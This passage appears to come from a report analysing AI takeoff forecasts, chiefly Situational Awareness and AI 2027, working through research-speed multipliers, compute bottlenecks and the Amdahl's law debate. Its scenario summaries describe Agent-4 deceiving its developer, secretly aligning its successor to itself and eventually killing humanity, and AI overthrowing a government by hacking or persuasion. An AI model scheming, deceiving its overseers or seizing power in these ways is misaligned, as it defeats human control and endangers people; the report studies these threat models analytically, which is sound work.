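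An idea that is simple to state may still be hard to find. Some of the best researchers in the field worked with the error in the 2020 scaling rule until the 2022 correction. People also forget the many simple ideas that didn't work.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally short changes to a standard network, and ten of them bring large gains. A researcher who chose at random would have to test about a thousand changes for each success, even if each took only ten minutes to code. Only better judgment would reduce that number, but the number would matter less if experiments took little compute, because an AI with mediocre judgment could try thousands of ideas.

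This kind of search works only if small experiments can show which ideas are good. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies whether they can as a key point of disagreement about fast takeoff. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that matter more at larger scales, and that better data may explain most software progress. If so, an AI that tested short formulas on small networks would miss much of what has made models better.

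Perhaps Aschenbrenner's best argument is in a footnote. AI researchers know their own job very well, which makes it easier for them to train models to do it, and their employers have a strong incentive to speed up research. This argument holds even if the job is hard. It is also a prediction about what companies will train their models to do, and Field's interviews later supported it.

### A hundred million researchers

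The speed-up argument is separate, and it starts with the number of AI researchers that a company could run. Aschenbrenner's calculation goes as follows:

1. By 2027, AI companies would have chips equivalent to tens of millions of A100s, at a cost of about $1 an hour for each A100.
2. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, or pieces of text, so a dollar bought about 33,000. At that price, 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
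3. A person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens an hour would match 167 million people, which he rounded to 200 million.
4. Keeping half the chips for experiments would leave about 100 million.

Aschenbrenner wrote that the exact numbers didn't matter much, and he was right. Even if his estimate was ten times too high, there would still be ten million AI researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading company in 2024. But he calculated only the quantity of thought and assumed its quality. GPT-4 Turbo already produced tokens at that price, and no company could have replaced its research team with it.

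Aschenbrenner also expected the copies to think much faster than people. He cited an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company could exchange k³ copies of a model for one copy running k² times as fast. With k = 5, it would give up 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast. The fast copy would do a fifth as much work as the 125 combined, but it would finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner.

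He put the total increase in research effort at about a millionfold, but he claimed only a tenfold speed-up. Algorithmic efficiency would improve by 5 OOMs a year instead of 0.5, compressing a decade of progress into a year. If progress is proportional to effort raised to some power λ, his numbers imply:

10 = 1,000,000^λ, so λ = 1/6

Each doubling of research effort would then make progress only 12% faster. This is a cautious estimate compared with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which implies an exponent of 0.415. At that exponent, a millionfold increase in effort would speed up progress 309-fold. However, nobody has seen research effort grow a millionfold while the number of chips stayed the same, and at some point extra researchers might add nothing.

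### The shortage of chips

Aschenbrenner thought the most important bottleneck was probably the shortage of compute for experiments. His 100 million automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers, and might spend their time waiting for results. He argued they could still get at least ten times as much out of each chip.

Much of that gain would come from smaller experiments. The original transformer was trained on eight chips in a few days. By the end of 2027, he estimated, a leading company could train a model as large as GPT-4 in about a minute. At that rate, 100,000 such experiments a year would take up about a fifth of its training cluster's time.

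Automated researchers could also waste less computing power. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with Aschenbrenner that researchers could use three to ten times less on most projects if they avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. That saving alone would nearly account for the tenfold gain, although the estimate comes from informal conversations. Each improvement in efficiency would also let the same chips run more experiments.

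Tom Davidson tested this reasoning in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a standard formula from economics, in which today's compute, labour and speed of progress all equal 1:

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. The table gives that maximum and the speed the formula implies for Aschenbrenner's millionfold increase in labour.

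| ρ | Maximum speed with unlimited labour | Speed with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 24 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 109 |
| 0 | No maximum | 1,000 |

A tenfold speed-up requires ρ to be above about −0.29. Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, and a tenfold speed-up would be impossible across most of that range.

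Davidson thought ρ was probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and they cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. He also argued that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson answered that companies' largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's chip supply, so the number of possible experiments near that size had fallen over ten years without slowing progress.

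Readers raised a similar point in comments on the version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* posted on the forum LessWrong. One argued that the ratio of labour to compute had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck, and Davidson found this persuasive. Another objected that compute had become far cheaper relative to wages over the same period. Companies would have bought more of it for that reason alone, so the change in the ratio doesn't show how well one input can replace the other.

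Davidson tentatively estimated a 10–40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of progress in under a year without more hardware. Aschenbrenner was more confident, writing that the "mainline expectation" should be a transition from automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI within a year or, at most, a few years.

### Why don't academics speed things up?

Aschenbrenner credited his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling version of the compute objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies produce most of the algorithmic progress at the frontier. If extra researchers were so useful, the academics should be contributing more. Bradbury argued that they lack the computing power to do so.

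Aschenbrenner replied that only a few thousand of the academics were about as good as the companies' researchers, and that until recently most of them hadn't worked on language models. They also lacked the companies' private knowledge of how to train large models, so they often worked on the wrong problems or compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines. AI systems doing research inside a company would have that knowledge. He added that Google DeepMind reportedly had much more compute for experiments than OpenAI but didn't seem to be making much faster algorithmic progress. This last reply is weak because it relies on a rumour and the two companies differ in many other ways.

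A better answer seems to follow from his own numbers. With an exponent of one sixth, adding 3,000 researchers to the companies' 1,000, all equally good, would speed up progress by only about 26%. Adding 30,000 instead would speed it up by only 77%. Bradbury's observation is therefore compatible with Aschenbrenner's claim, which requires each extra researcher to contribute very little. It would be a much bigger problem for a claim that a millionfold increase in effort would speed up progress a thousandfold.

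### The last tenth of the job

Aschenbrenner accepted that people would remain a bottleneck until AI could do all of an AI researcher's job, and he expected the last 10% to be especially hard to automate. An early system might write better code than the best engineers but have blind spots elsewhere. He guessed that this would delay full automation by only a couple of years, until further unhobbling or another generation of models filled the gaps.

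This guess relies on the recent pace of progress and leaves open what the last tenth consists of. A better model may soon take it over if it is mostly routine supervision, but if it is research taste, two more years of progress in coding might not be enough. Progress could still be rapid during a long delay before full automation if the remaining work took up little of researchers' time, as with Karnofsky's last 1% of research.

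Aschenbrenner also expected the delay to leave AI far beyond people at some research skills by the time it reached human level at its weakest. Developers would therefore have to make superhuman systems safe before they had a complete automated researcher to help them.

### When ideas run out

Aschenbrenner also considered whether AI researchers would run out of easy improvements. He thought it plausible that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient, since the field had achieved a similar gain in the previous decade and current methods were still crude. He agreed that each further gain would take more effort, but offered a rough calculation to show that progress could still feed itself:

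1. At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithms become 100 times as efficient in four years.
2. Over four years, research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold.
3. Once AI does the research, algorithms that are 100 times as efficient let the same chips run 100 times as many researchers.
4. The next 100-fold gain needs only about ten times as many, so it arrives sooner than the last.

This leaves out the compute used for experiments. If that compute grew as fast as training compute, it also rose about 100-fold in those four years, whereas the automated researchers would have roughly the same chips throughout. Compared with the historical pattern, they would have ten times as much labour but only a hundredth as much compute. If progress depends on labour^a × compute^(1 − a), the extra labour makes up for the missing compute only when *a* is at least two thirds.

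Davidson was more optimistic, and judged the returns to research "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if compute is not a hard bottleneck. Aschenbrenner also argued that even if the process couldn't sustain itself, a one-time millionfold increase in research effort might still bring several orders of magnitude of progress before it faded. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree about these questions mainly because they have little strong evidence.

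### AI research before haircuts

Aschenbrenner answered the question of order more clearly than most authors. People might still be getting haircuts as normal, he wrote, while AI transformed AI research. He expected events to unfold roughly like this:

1. AI automates AI research. The first AGIs may still be unable to do some other kinds of work.
2. Automated researchers remove those limitations, and AI becomes able to do all cognitive work.
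3. Superintelligent AI solves robotics and speeds up the rest of science.
4. Robots build factories and more robots, and economic growth rises to 30% a year or more.

The first step doesn't depend on the inclusion assumption, because it may come before AI can do most other jobs. If broad automation is measured by jobs, it might have to wait for robots. The later steps assume the reverse, that AI that is very good at AI research can acquire nearly every other ability. Aschenbrenner defended this best for robotics. He regarded it as mainly a problem of algorithms, because he thought the hardware was well on its way to being solved. He acknowledged that robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, and expected research, testing and production to take a few years. He gave much less reason to think that better algorithms alone would teach AI the jobs that people learn through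 years of practice with patients, pupils or clients.

Aschenbrenner noted that if AI research is easier to automate than biology, an intelligence explosion could happen before AI makes biological weapons much more dangerous. There might then be no frightening but limited incident beforehand to warn governments and perhaps persuade them to act.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligent systems could overthrow the US government even without robots, by hacking military systems, persuading generals or paying someone to make a biological weapon. He worried about who would control such systems, but also saw a real possibility that people would lose control altogether as they handed more and more decisions to AI during a very fast transition.

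### The timetable so far

Allowing for the bottlenecks, Aschenbrenner offered a slower version of his forecast.

| Dates | What AI can do | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Nearly replace engineers, with blind spots in other areas | Work is 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 2027/28 | Automate more than 90% of research | Progress is at least 3 times as fast |
| 2028/29 | Automate research fully, leading to superintelligence | Progress is at least 10 times as fast |

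December 2026 falls within the first stage, and the description of what AI can do fits well. OpenAI's agents, for example, already do much of the company's research work under human direction. The pace is harder to judge because OpenAI's figures don't measure progress directly.

In a March 2026 review, Harris concluded that the remote colleague Aschenbrenner had imagined didn't exist yet, but that AI's recent gains in software engineering had made AGI by 2027 more credible than it had looked six months earlier. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), whose author also used Claude for much of the research and drafting, likewise left the 2027 prediction open in mid-2026. It rated AI's coding as strong but found no demonstration of AI doing research from start to finish on its own.

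Critics disputed Aschenbrenner's later dates from opposite directions. Timothy B. Lee, in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's “situational awareness”* (2024), expected no intelligence explosion this decade, "or maybe ever". Mowshowitz doubted that scaling alone would produce AI able to replace remote workers, but thought that if it did, Aschenbrenner's timetable from then on was "strangely slow".

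## AI 2027 and its takeoff forecast, April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after *Situational Awareness*, presents a similar order of events as a month-by-month story. Its five writers imagine a leading American company, OpenBrain, that trains AI systems to do AI research and, in one of two endings, loses control of them. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster. Supplements to the story estimate when AI could take over the coding in AI research and how quickly superintelligence would follow.

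### A company that automates its own research first

OpenBrain wants to beat its American competitors and China, and it expects to move faster as it automates more of its own research. From late 2025 it therefore concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the results with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone.

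| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes well under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research, and most human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
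| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 |

In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own use until July 2027, when it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a weaker model that costs a tenth as much to run. Agent-3-mini is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and other companies use it for all sorts of remote work. Automating most of the economy takes longer, and in *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander put that at around 2029.

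In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates research as a deliberate strategy, rather than by discovering that an AI built for office work is also good at research. The company doesn't sell a cheap remote worker until July, which makes research automation look further ahead of other work than it is. Agent-3 could presumably have done many remote jobs in March if OpenBrain had sold it, and AI doesn't match the best human researchers at everything until August. AI becomes capable of coding first, then the rest of AI research and much other desk work at about the same time, and physical work last.

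AI 2027 gives three reasons why Agent-1 would be so good at AI research: OpenBrain makes it a priority, the company has its own large codebase to train on, and a computer can easily check whether code works. The first reason applies to all of AI research. The other two mostly explain skill at coding, and AI 2027 says research taste is harder to train because there is less data and it takes longer to learn whether a decision was good.

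OpenBrain's solution is to have its superhuman coders build better training exercises. In one of these, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. Because the company trains for research ability, the story doesn't need the inclusion assumption, though it does need this kind of training to work.

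Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI had argued that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it after general labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, agreed about the breadth but still expected AI research to be automated early, partly for Aschenbrenner's reasons (companies' incentives and the lack of physical work) and partly because the data is easy to obtain. They also noted that coding had so far been one of the jobs most exposed to AI. Alexander added in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that research inside a data centre avoids the delays of building factories and satisfying regulators.

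The takeover begins with Agent-4. Its training has rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. In September, the company finds suggestive evidence of this but no proof, and its Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its expanding factories (quoted in *When Decades Become Days*, an essay by the software engineer Steve Newman). In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

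### When the superhuman coder might arrive

Everything in the scenario after March 2027 depends on the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI efficient enough for a company to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include building and running experiments, but not choosing which ones to run.

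A superhuman coder could therefore have poor research taste and still meet the definition. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first one to have at least the taste of a median frontier researcher. The takeoff forecast places its taste lower, at the 25th percentile.

AI 2027 estimated the arrival date of a superhuman coder in two ways. One extends the trend in METR's time horizon. At 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%, the horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, and AI 2027 estimated that it was doubling every four and a half months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, while Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks. If a work-year is 2,000 hours, Lifland's figure is about 16 doublings away, or about six years if the doubling time stays constant.

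But Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Sixteen doublings would then take only about three years. An unlimited number would take 45 months (4.5/0.1), so under this assumption AI would reach the horizon the coder needs by the end of 2028, whether that is ten years or a thousand.

The other method starts from the point when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of short tasks in AI research engineering. It then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as huge codebases, vague instructions and several projects at once. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months, Jurkovic's to 33, and those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to 75.

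After allowing for wars, recessions and other things outside the models, the forecasters gave these dates for a superhuman coder:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch (three people) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians are later than the story's date. The writers considered 2027 one of the most likely individual years, which is compatible with thinking that the coder would probably arrive later. In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland changed both models' results to dates about two years later. The forecasters later found a programming error that had made one model's median about nine months too early, and they have since replaced both models.

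### Four milestones

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates what happens next if the computing power used for training does not increase. Any acceleration must therefore come from better software.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and in many copies | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5 |
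| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's entire job, but faster and in many copies | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | – | 2,000 |

"Human-only time" is how long human researchers would need to cross the gap with a fixed stock of chips and no help from the new AI. The multiplier converts that into a shorter calendar time.

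To count as "vastly better" than the company's best researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher must be twice as far above that person, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above the company's median researcher. If the best researcher's work is worth five times the median researcher's, the AI's must be worth 25 times the best researcher's.

### Does good coding lead to good research?

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is a smaller version of the shift this report examines. A superhuman coder can do most of the work, measured by hours, but may or may not be able to do the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the possibilities into four cases.

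| What the coder needs to become a researcher | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| New training exercises that need no more computing power than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training exercises that need much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives a 15% chance that an AI trained to code would need nothing more to do research. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. An AI might pick up research skills while learning to code, if coding and research are similar enough. A great engineer and a great scientist might also share the same general habits, such as planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

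**New exercises using existing chips (25%).** The coder may never have practised research. Its developers could set it tasks such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or managing a team of other AIs. They could also take an AI whose training data stops six months ago and ask it to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. People would need time to design and test these exercises, but they wouldn't need more chips.

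**Compute-heavy new exercises (30%).** Research practice might involve large teams of agents working on big projects that would take humans years, compared with months for coding practice. The company's existing chips couldn't support this until researchers found more efficient algorithms.

**A scientific problem (30%).** Research might require learning from very few examples, which existing methods might be unable to teach however much is spent. Alternatively, research might be too hard to grade. Tests can grade code, but no test shows whether a paper has advanced the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected people to need years, but not decades, to solve such a problem, because game-playing AI had overcome several comparable barriers in about a decade.

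The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives an 85% chance that a brilliant AI coder would still lack something needed to be a brilliant researcher, which is much more careful than assuming that the first skill brings the second. The percentages are judgments, not based on experiments, and none of the forecast's cases includes a barrier that would delay people for fifty years.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast defends its short takeoff times mainly on the grounds that it already assumes a superhuman coder by March 2027. It argues that most barriers that could block an AI researcher that year would also have blocked the coder. It gives the example of writing secure code that faithfully captures what a scientist wants, which is also hard to grade. This argument works for skills that coding and research share. It is weaker if developers reach the coder through enormous amounts of practice on problems with checkable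 answers, because success on those would reveal little about performance on problems without such answers.

### A multiplier of 5 for the coder

A superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, but research as a whole much less. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to think about the results. They estimated the overall effect by listing what a company could do with almost instant coding:

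- *Give the best project all the chips (1.5 to 3 times faster).* A team with a fifth of the company's chips wouldn't go five times as fast with all of them, because most would sit idle while the team wrote code. With instant coding, it nearly could.
- *Run smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2).*
- *Waste less (1.2 to 2).* AI could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.
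- *Run more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5).*
- *Suffer from sameness (0.8 to 1).* Copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

These combine to about 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

### From 417, 26 and 24 to 25

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research. The first starts from the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and extends the list of gains used for the coder to include better research taste. This gives a multiplier of 417, which the forecast rejects as intuitively too high.

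Their second method built up the answer in steps, starting with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast but have no extra chips. Each of them would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, so the effect depends on how badly that would hurt. Kokotajlo and Lifland had two informal polls:

- On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the computing power. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast.
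- On Slack, six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times as fast with ten times the computing power, and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Their answers to the second question ranged from 0.2 to 1.

They thought frontier research depended more on computing power than these people's work did, so they lowered 0.6 to 0.4. From there the calculation runs as follows:

1. If a tenth of the computing power leaves 40% of the speed, they estimated that a thirtieth leaves about 22%. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7. (The formula in their footnote actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)
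2. There would also be 30 times as many AI researchers as people. They guessed that this would triple progress.
3. Every copy would be as good as the company's best researcher, which they estimated would multiply progress by 2.5.
4. The copies would be less varied than a human team. This cuts the total roughly in half.

The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The same steps give about 50 with the Slack group's median of 0.6 instead of the adjusted value of 0.4, and about 10 with the group's lowest answer, 0.2.

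The 2.5 in step 3 comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has some excellent researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland used the square root, 2.5.

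The third method used interviews that Forethought published in March 2025 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast, and enough extra chips to run them. Estimates of how much this would speed up AI progress centred on a factor of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that figure because they were forecasting only software progress, which accounts for about half of the total. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI in their forecast would match the best researcher rather than copy every employee. Their resulting estimate was a factor of 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

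The takeoff forecast describes the close agreement between its second and third methods as surprising, and settles on 25. But the two methods aren't independent, because both use the 2.5 from the same eight friends. If the true figure were 1.25, the bottom of the range, both results would fall to about 12.

The 417 problem also appeared in the five interviewees' estimates. Their separate estimates of the gain from each improvement multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of 5. People seem to overestimate when they break research into parts, perhaps because the gains overlap. The coder's multiplier of 5 comes from this kind of breakdown, which Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged was a reason to lower it.

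Forethought's interviewees weren't typical. It found them through professional networks and thought they best represented researchers who expect fast progress. Small samples like this were still probably the best evidence available. One interviewee also considered the scenario unrealistic because they expected AI to be much better than people at some things and worse at others.

All of these polls are evidence about speed-up, not about whether AI will be able to do the research.

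The higher multipliers extrapolate further from the views of the same eight people, who thought that differences in research taste alone would make a company of its best researchers 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which raises the multiplier about tenfold (3.25² ≈ 10), to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland added another factor of 8 for superintelligence because they saw no sign of diminishing returns among the best human researchers and inferred that there was a lot of room above them.

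### How 118 years become ten months

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human work (4 + 19 + 95). A short calculation shows how the multipliers compress them. Suppose a gap takes *Y* human-only years, and the multiplier rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as AI progresses across it. When a fraction *p* of the work is complete, the multiplier is *a*(*b*/*a*)^*p*. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives:

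time = *Y* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

| Gap | *Y* | *a* to *b* | Formula | Median in the forecast's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

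Kokotajlo and Lifland ran code that drew many random values for the human-only times. The formula is a separate check on the forecast, and its results are close to theirs. Most of the difference in the top row comes from the 15% chance that the first gap doesn't exist, which reduces the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the answer to 0.34.

The total is about ten months. The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, slightly later than that total implies, because adding the medians of lopsided distributions doesn't give the median of their sum. Its 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters expected slower progress, with medians of about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second.

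If the multiplier stayed at 5, the 118 years of work would take 24 years. If every multiplier were half as large, the ten months would become twenty.

The forecast depends just as much on the human-only times, and the 19-year figure depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of cumulative research produces *r* doublings in the value of an AI's research work. They estimated that AI would first match a median OpenBrain researcher after people had done about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and would match the best researcher after another five years' worth.

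Going from 10 to 15 multiplies the total by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so researchers must multiply the total by 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, and that takes 19 years. These numbers imply that *r* is about 4. They reported that Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model they drew on, had estimated 2 in 2022 and had since lowered it to 1.2. Putting those values into the same formulas has a large effect:

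| *r* | Human-only years from AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 4 months |
| 2 | 89 | 1 year 5 months |
| 1.2 | 521 | 8 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their higher value by arguing that Davidson mainly measured efficiency, or how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. New algorithms can also do things that old ones couldn't do with any amount of computing power. This is a fair point and makes the two estimates hard to compare directly, but nobody has measured how much these new abilities add. Most of the difference between an explosion lasting months and one lasting a decade therefore comes from a number the forecasters chose largely by intuition.

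### The Amdahl's law objection

Steve Newman objected to the multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, published the same month. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that can't speed up limits how much the whole process can. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks rests on the same principle. A multiplier of 25 allows at most 96 minutes of unaccelerated work in a 40-hour week, and a multiplier of 2,000 allows at most 72 seconds.

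Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't run them any faster than people, and supposed that running experiments takes half of researchers' time. If the AI's experiments are ten times as informative, progress could be ten times as fast even if each experiment takes just as long, although Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two.

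Newman replied that AI research is more than two activities, one of which can make up for the other. It also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, supervising training runs and testing for safety, and it may eventually need experts in fields such as law and business. Some of these will be harder to automate than others. He also expected skill at choosing experiments to come too late to help in the early stages. He wrote that a multiplier of 2,000 was "pricing to perfection", meaning that it assumed everything would go right.

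The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that Newman had misread the milestones. In a comment that Newman quoted in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he argued that each milestone refers to the AI's *weakest* relevant ability. On this reading, a superhuman AI researcher must outperform people at every task that would otherwise hold up the research, so by definition no slow human part remains. Greenblatt thought such an AI would have to be "better than humans at basically everything except vision". He later softened this, saying it would probably have to compete with the best human experts at nearly everything else and surpass them at the central parts of AI research.

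Newman withdrew the Amdahl objection but didn't become much more confident in the forecast. He reasoned that if the milestones are that demanding, AI will take longer to reach them. He now doubted how soon anyone could build a superhuman AI researcher, rather than what one could achieve.

Greenblatt's reading protects the multiplier of 25 from Amdahl's law, though not from a shortage of chips. But it also means the four human-only years must cover much more progress, from an AI that is superb at coding but has below-average research taste to one that rivals the best experts at almost all intellectual tasks. The four cases discuss research skills and hardly mention other fields.

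Lifland interpreted the definition more narrowly. He said it should cover whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI research, but probably not collecting data from people. He hadn't put much effort into drawing the exact boundary, because he expected AI's abilities to be less uneven than Newman did.

His reason is that the feedback from tests, which makes coding look easy to automate, is mostly available on short tasks. A coding project that takes a person months has few checkable results along the way, and its goals are often vague. AI that can handle such a project must already have learned to work without constant feedback, so it should soon be able to do other kinds of long, vague work. If he is right, a superhuman coder would be hard to build but quick to turn into a researcher. Newman took this to mean that the coder itself would be close to AGI,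 and pointed out that people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help.

Another commenter asked Newman to imagine a company with only 300 researchers, all of ordinary ability and a hundred times slower than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI with the same chips, and that far better and faster researchers should therefore bring large gains. Newman found this helpful but still suspected that improving AI involves activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. He wanted someone to list them all.

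### From AI research to every cognitive task

In the last gap, AI that is vastly better than people at AI research becomes vastly better at everything else. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner also relied on this reverse claim, but the takeoff forecast is unusual in putting numbers on it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gap in "jumps", each as large as the advance from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. They allowed a bit less than one jump because superintelligence must beat the best person in a whole profession, not just in one company. They added only half a jump to extend this from AI research to all cognitive tasks. They then rounded the total of 1.25 up to 1.5 to allow for diminishing returns. With their central values, 1.5 jumps equal about 80 years of human work, and the full simulation gave a median of 95 years.

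The forecast's 80% interval for those 95 years runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. At the assumed multipliers, the low end would take a day and a half and the high end about 1,700 years. AI 2027's takeoff forecast calls the upper figure probably too high, but says it is at least conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically before superintelligence if nobody added computing power.

The half jump for generality is their estimate of how much harder it is to be superhuman at everything than at AI research alone. Changing only that number, and leaving out the final rounding, gives:

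| Jumps needed to extend to all cognitive tasks | Human-only years for the whole gap | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 280 | 6 months |
| 5 | 3,500 | 6 years |

The forecast could still hold despite a fairly large mistake here, because AI research would be going hundreds of times faster than normal by then, but a tenfold mistake would make it wrong.

The forecast supports the half jump with one sentence, which predicts that many skills will transfer from AI research to other fields, especially if developers train the AI in environments designed to teach general skills. One reader thought such an important step needed much more argument. Lifland agreed, saying they "didn't get around to it", and gave two reasons to expect the transfer in the comments that Newman collected. First, to be superhuman at long and varied research projects, an AI needs planning and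 persistence that should work in other fields too. Second, once it learns from data more efficiently than people do, it can quickly pick up the knowledge a new field requires.

Both reasons are plausible. Planning and persistence probably transfer between fields, at least in people. Efficient learning is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on AI research resembling law or medicine, only on the AI being able to learn those fields from fewer examples. But the AI still needs those examples, and in some fields they take time to become available.

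Newman emphasised this in *When Decades Become Days*. Waymo has spent many years testing driverless cars on real roads, but nobody seems to have foreseen that idle cars in its rented San Francisco car park would start honking at one another in the middle of the night. The pace of *AI 2027* leaves little time for such discoveries. AI would have to become superhuman at biology with limited help from biologists, and at business strategy with few chances to run a business.

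OpenBrain gets some experience of this kind, since customers use Agent-3-mini for five months before superintelligence arrives in December 2027. That is long enough to learn whether an AI writes good marketing copy or answers customers politely, but too short to learn whether most business strategies or cancer treatments worked.

The takeover can begin before AI masters all of this. Agent-4 begins to work against OpenBrain in September, when it is a superhuman AI researcher and an excellent hacker. By then it runs the company's cybersecurity and is helping to design its own successor. If the last gap took ten years instead of two months, people would have much longer to notice and respond, but they would already be depending on an AI that was deceiving them.

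## Accounts that put other jobs first or leave AI research out, 2019–2025

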